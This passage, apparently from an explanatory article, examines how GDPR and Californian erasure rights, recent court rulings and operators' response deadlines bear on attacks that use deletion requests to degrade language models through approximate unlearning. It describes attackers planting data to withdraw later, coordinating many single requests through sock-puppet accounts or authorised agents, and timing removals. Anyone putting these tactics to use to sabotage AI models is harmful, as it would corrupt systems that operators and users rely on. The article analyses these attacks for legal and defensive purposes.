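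- Genuine data are the hardest to refuse, since the person usually has a real right to withdraw them.

Identity checks would also obstruct Li and colleagues' attack on language models, which asks for the removal of carefully chosen entities. If the entities were people, OpenAI's procedure would require each of them to make the request or authorise someone else to. Companies and places have no right to erasure under the GDPR.

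The right to erasure in Article 17 has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal obligations and legal claims, but no general exception for requests that would make a model less accurate. The closest exception is for scientific research and statistics, where an operator can keep data if erasing them would seriously impair the work. That exception might help a hospital with a research model, but probably not a company with a commercial chatbot.

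Article 12 also lets an operator charge a fee or refuse if requests are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but the operator must prove that they are. California's privacy law has a nearly identical rule.

### What counts as abuse

In March 2026, the EU's highest court ruled on what makes a request excessive. The case, C-526/24, began when a man in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and soon afterwards asked for a copy of his personal data. The company refused, and he claimed compensation. Brillen Rottler argued that he routinely made such requests to different companies to collect damages.

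According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest March 2026* (2026), even a first request can be excessive. The test is whether the person is abusing the right, and repetition is only one example of abuse. A person abuses the right by meeting its formal conditions while pursuing another purpose, such as creating grounds for a compensation claim. The operator must prove the abuse from all the circumstances of the case, which can include a large number of similar requests to other companies. It may refuse only in exceptional cases.

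The ruling concerns access to data, but Article 12's rule on excessive requests also covers erasure. Someone who requests deletions to sabotage a model isn't using the right for its intended purpose, so a court could plausibly treat the requests as abuse. The argument would be strongest against an attacker who planted data to withdraw it later, since the man in the Brillen Rottler case had allegedly handed over his data for a similar reason.

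Proving abuse would be much harder. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the threshold is likely to be difficult to meet even for access requests. Brillen Rottler could point to public information about the requester's other claims, but an operator facing a slow attack might have no comparable evidence.

### How long an operator can wait

Operators in Europe normally have one month to respond to a request. According to Anthropic's notice on model training, the company can take up to two more months if a request is complex or the person has made several. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy* gives California's limit as 45 days, and the law allows one 45-day extension.

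These limits leave some room for processing requests in batches. If an operator started a new batch every two weeks, a request that just missed one would wait two weeks for the next, leaving about two weeks to finish the work. But Article 17 also requires erasure "without undue delay", so a regulator might object to a wait that served only the operator's convenience.

Full retraining may take longer than the limit allows, since retraining GPT-3 would take an estimated 34 days. If the law required an operator to remove one person's influence from a model of that size within a month, the operator would be under pressure to use a faster approximate method, which an attacker needs.

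### Many people asking once

A rule against repeated requests works best when one person makes them, because the operator can see the repetition and ask for an explanation. If 300 customers each file one request in a year, none of them has repeated anything, and the operator would have to show that each one was acting abusively. At OpenAI's 2024 volume, 300 requests would be about 0.04 per cent of the year's total.

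If one person controls all 300 accounts, however, an operator who linked them could treat the requests as repetitive, or reject them because the account holders don't exist. Asking for a government identity document would make the attack much more expensive, but it would also put off some honest people. A company that wants to protect privacy also has reason not to collect more documents than it needs.

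A group could get around the rule openly. Anthropic accepts requests from authorised agents who can prove their authority, and OpenAI accepts them from legal representatives. A privacy service or campaign group could therefore collect permission from thousands of people and decide when to send each request. It would have the control over timing that an attacker wants, even though each person asked only once. Its reasons might be entirely honest, as in an organised data strike.

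California's Delete Act makes it easier for many people to request deletion at once, by letting residents use a single state platform to send a request to every registered data broker (a company that sells information about people it has no direct relationship with). From August 2026, brokers must collect these requests at least every 45 days. The platform doesn't cover chatbot companies as such, but a broker that trained a model on its records would lose data from everyone who signed up. Those people may differ from the rest of the population, so the loss could bias the model even without an attacker.

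### Whether courts will require changes to models

Large AI companies' exposure could change if courts or regulators decided that deleting stored data and filtering answers were not enough. European regulators have left the question partly open. The European Data Protection Board holds that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, so the right to erasure might apply to some models. That doesn't mean operators must alter a model's parameters whenever someone asks for erasure.

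India is having a similar debate. On 29 May 2026 the Delhi High Court ruled in *Laksh Singh Yadav v. Union of India* that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) reports that people can now ask for their details to be removed or masked in online court records if continued access does disproportionate harm. Search engines can do this fairly easily, but lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for models that have already learned from those records.

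Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Mishra that AI models can't currently forget specific data completely, so the aim should be to stop them from revealing it. Anshul Verma of SKV Law Offices wants companies to remove the data from future training sets, and also to filter outputs, keep records that auditors can check and, where feasible, evaluate machine unlearning. Shiv Sapra of Kochhar & Co. says a company might need to combine several measures, including model updates.

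Narendran's approach would leave the model's parameters unchanged, so a slow attack could not degrade them, whereas regular updates through approximate unlearning would give an attacker a way to degrade the model gradually. Enforcement might favour filters, because the experts Mishra interviewed expect regulators to struggle to tell whether a company has removed someone's data from a model, whereas anyone can check whether a chatbot still repeats it.
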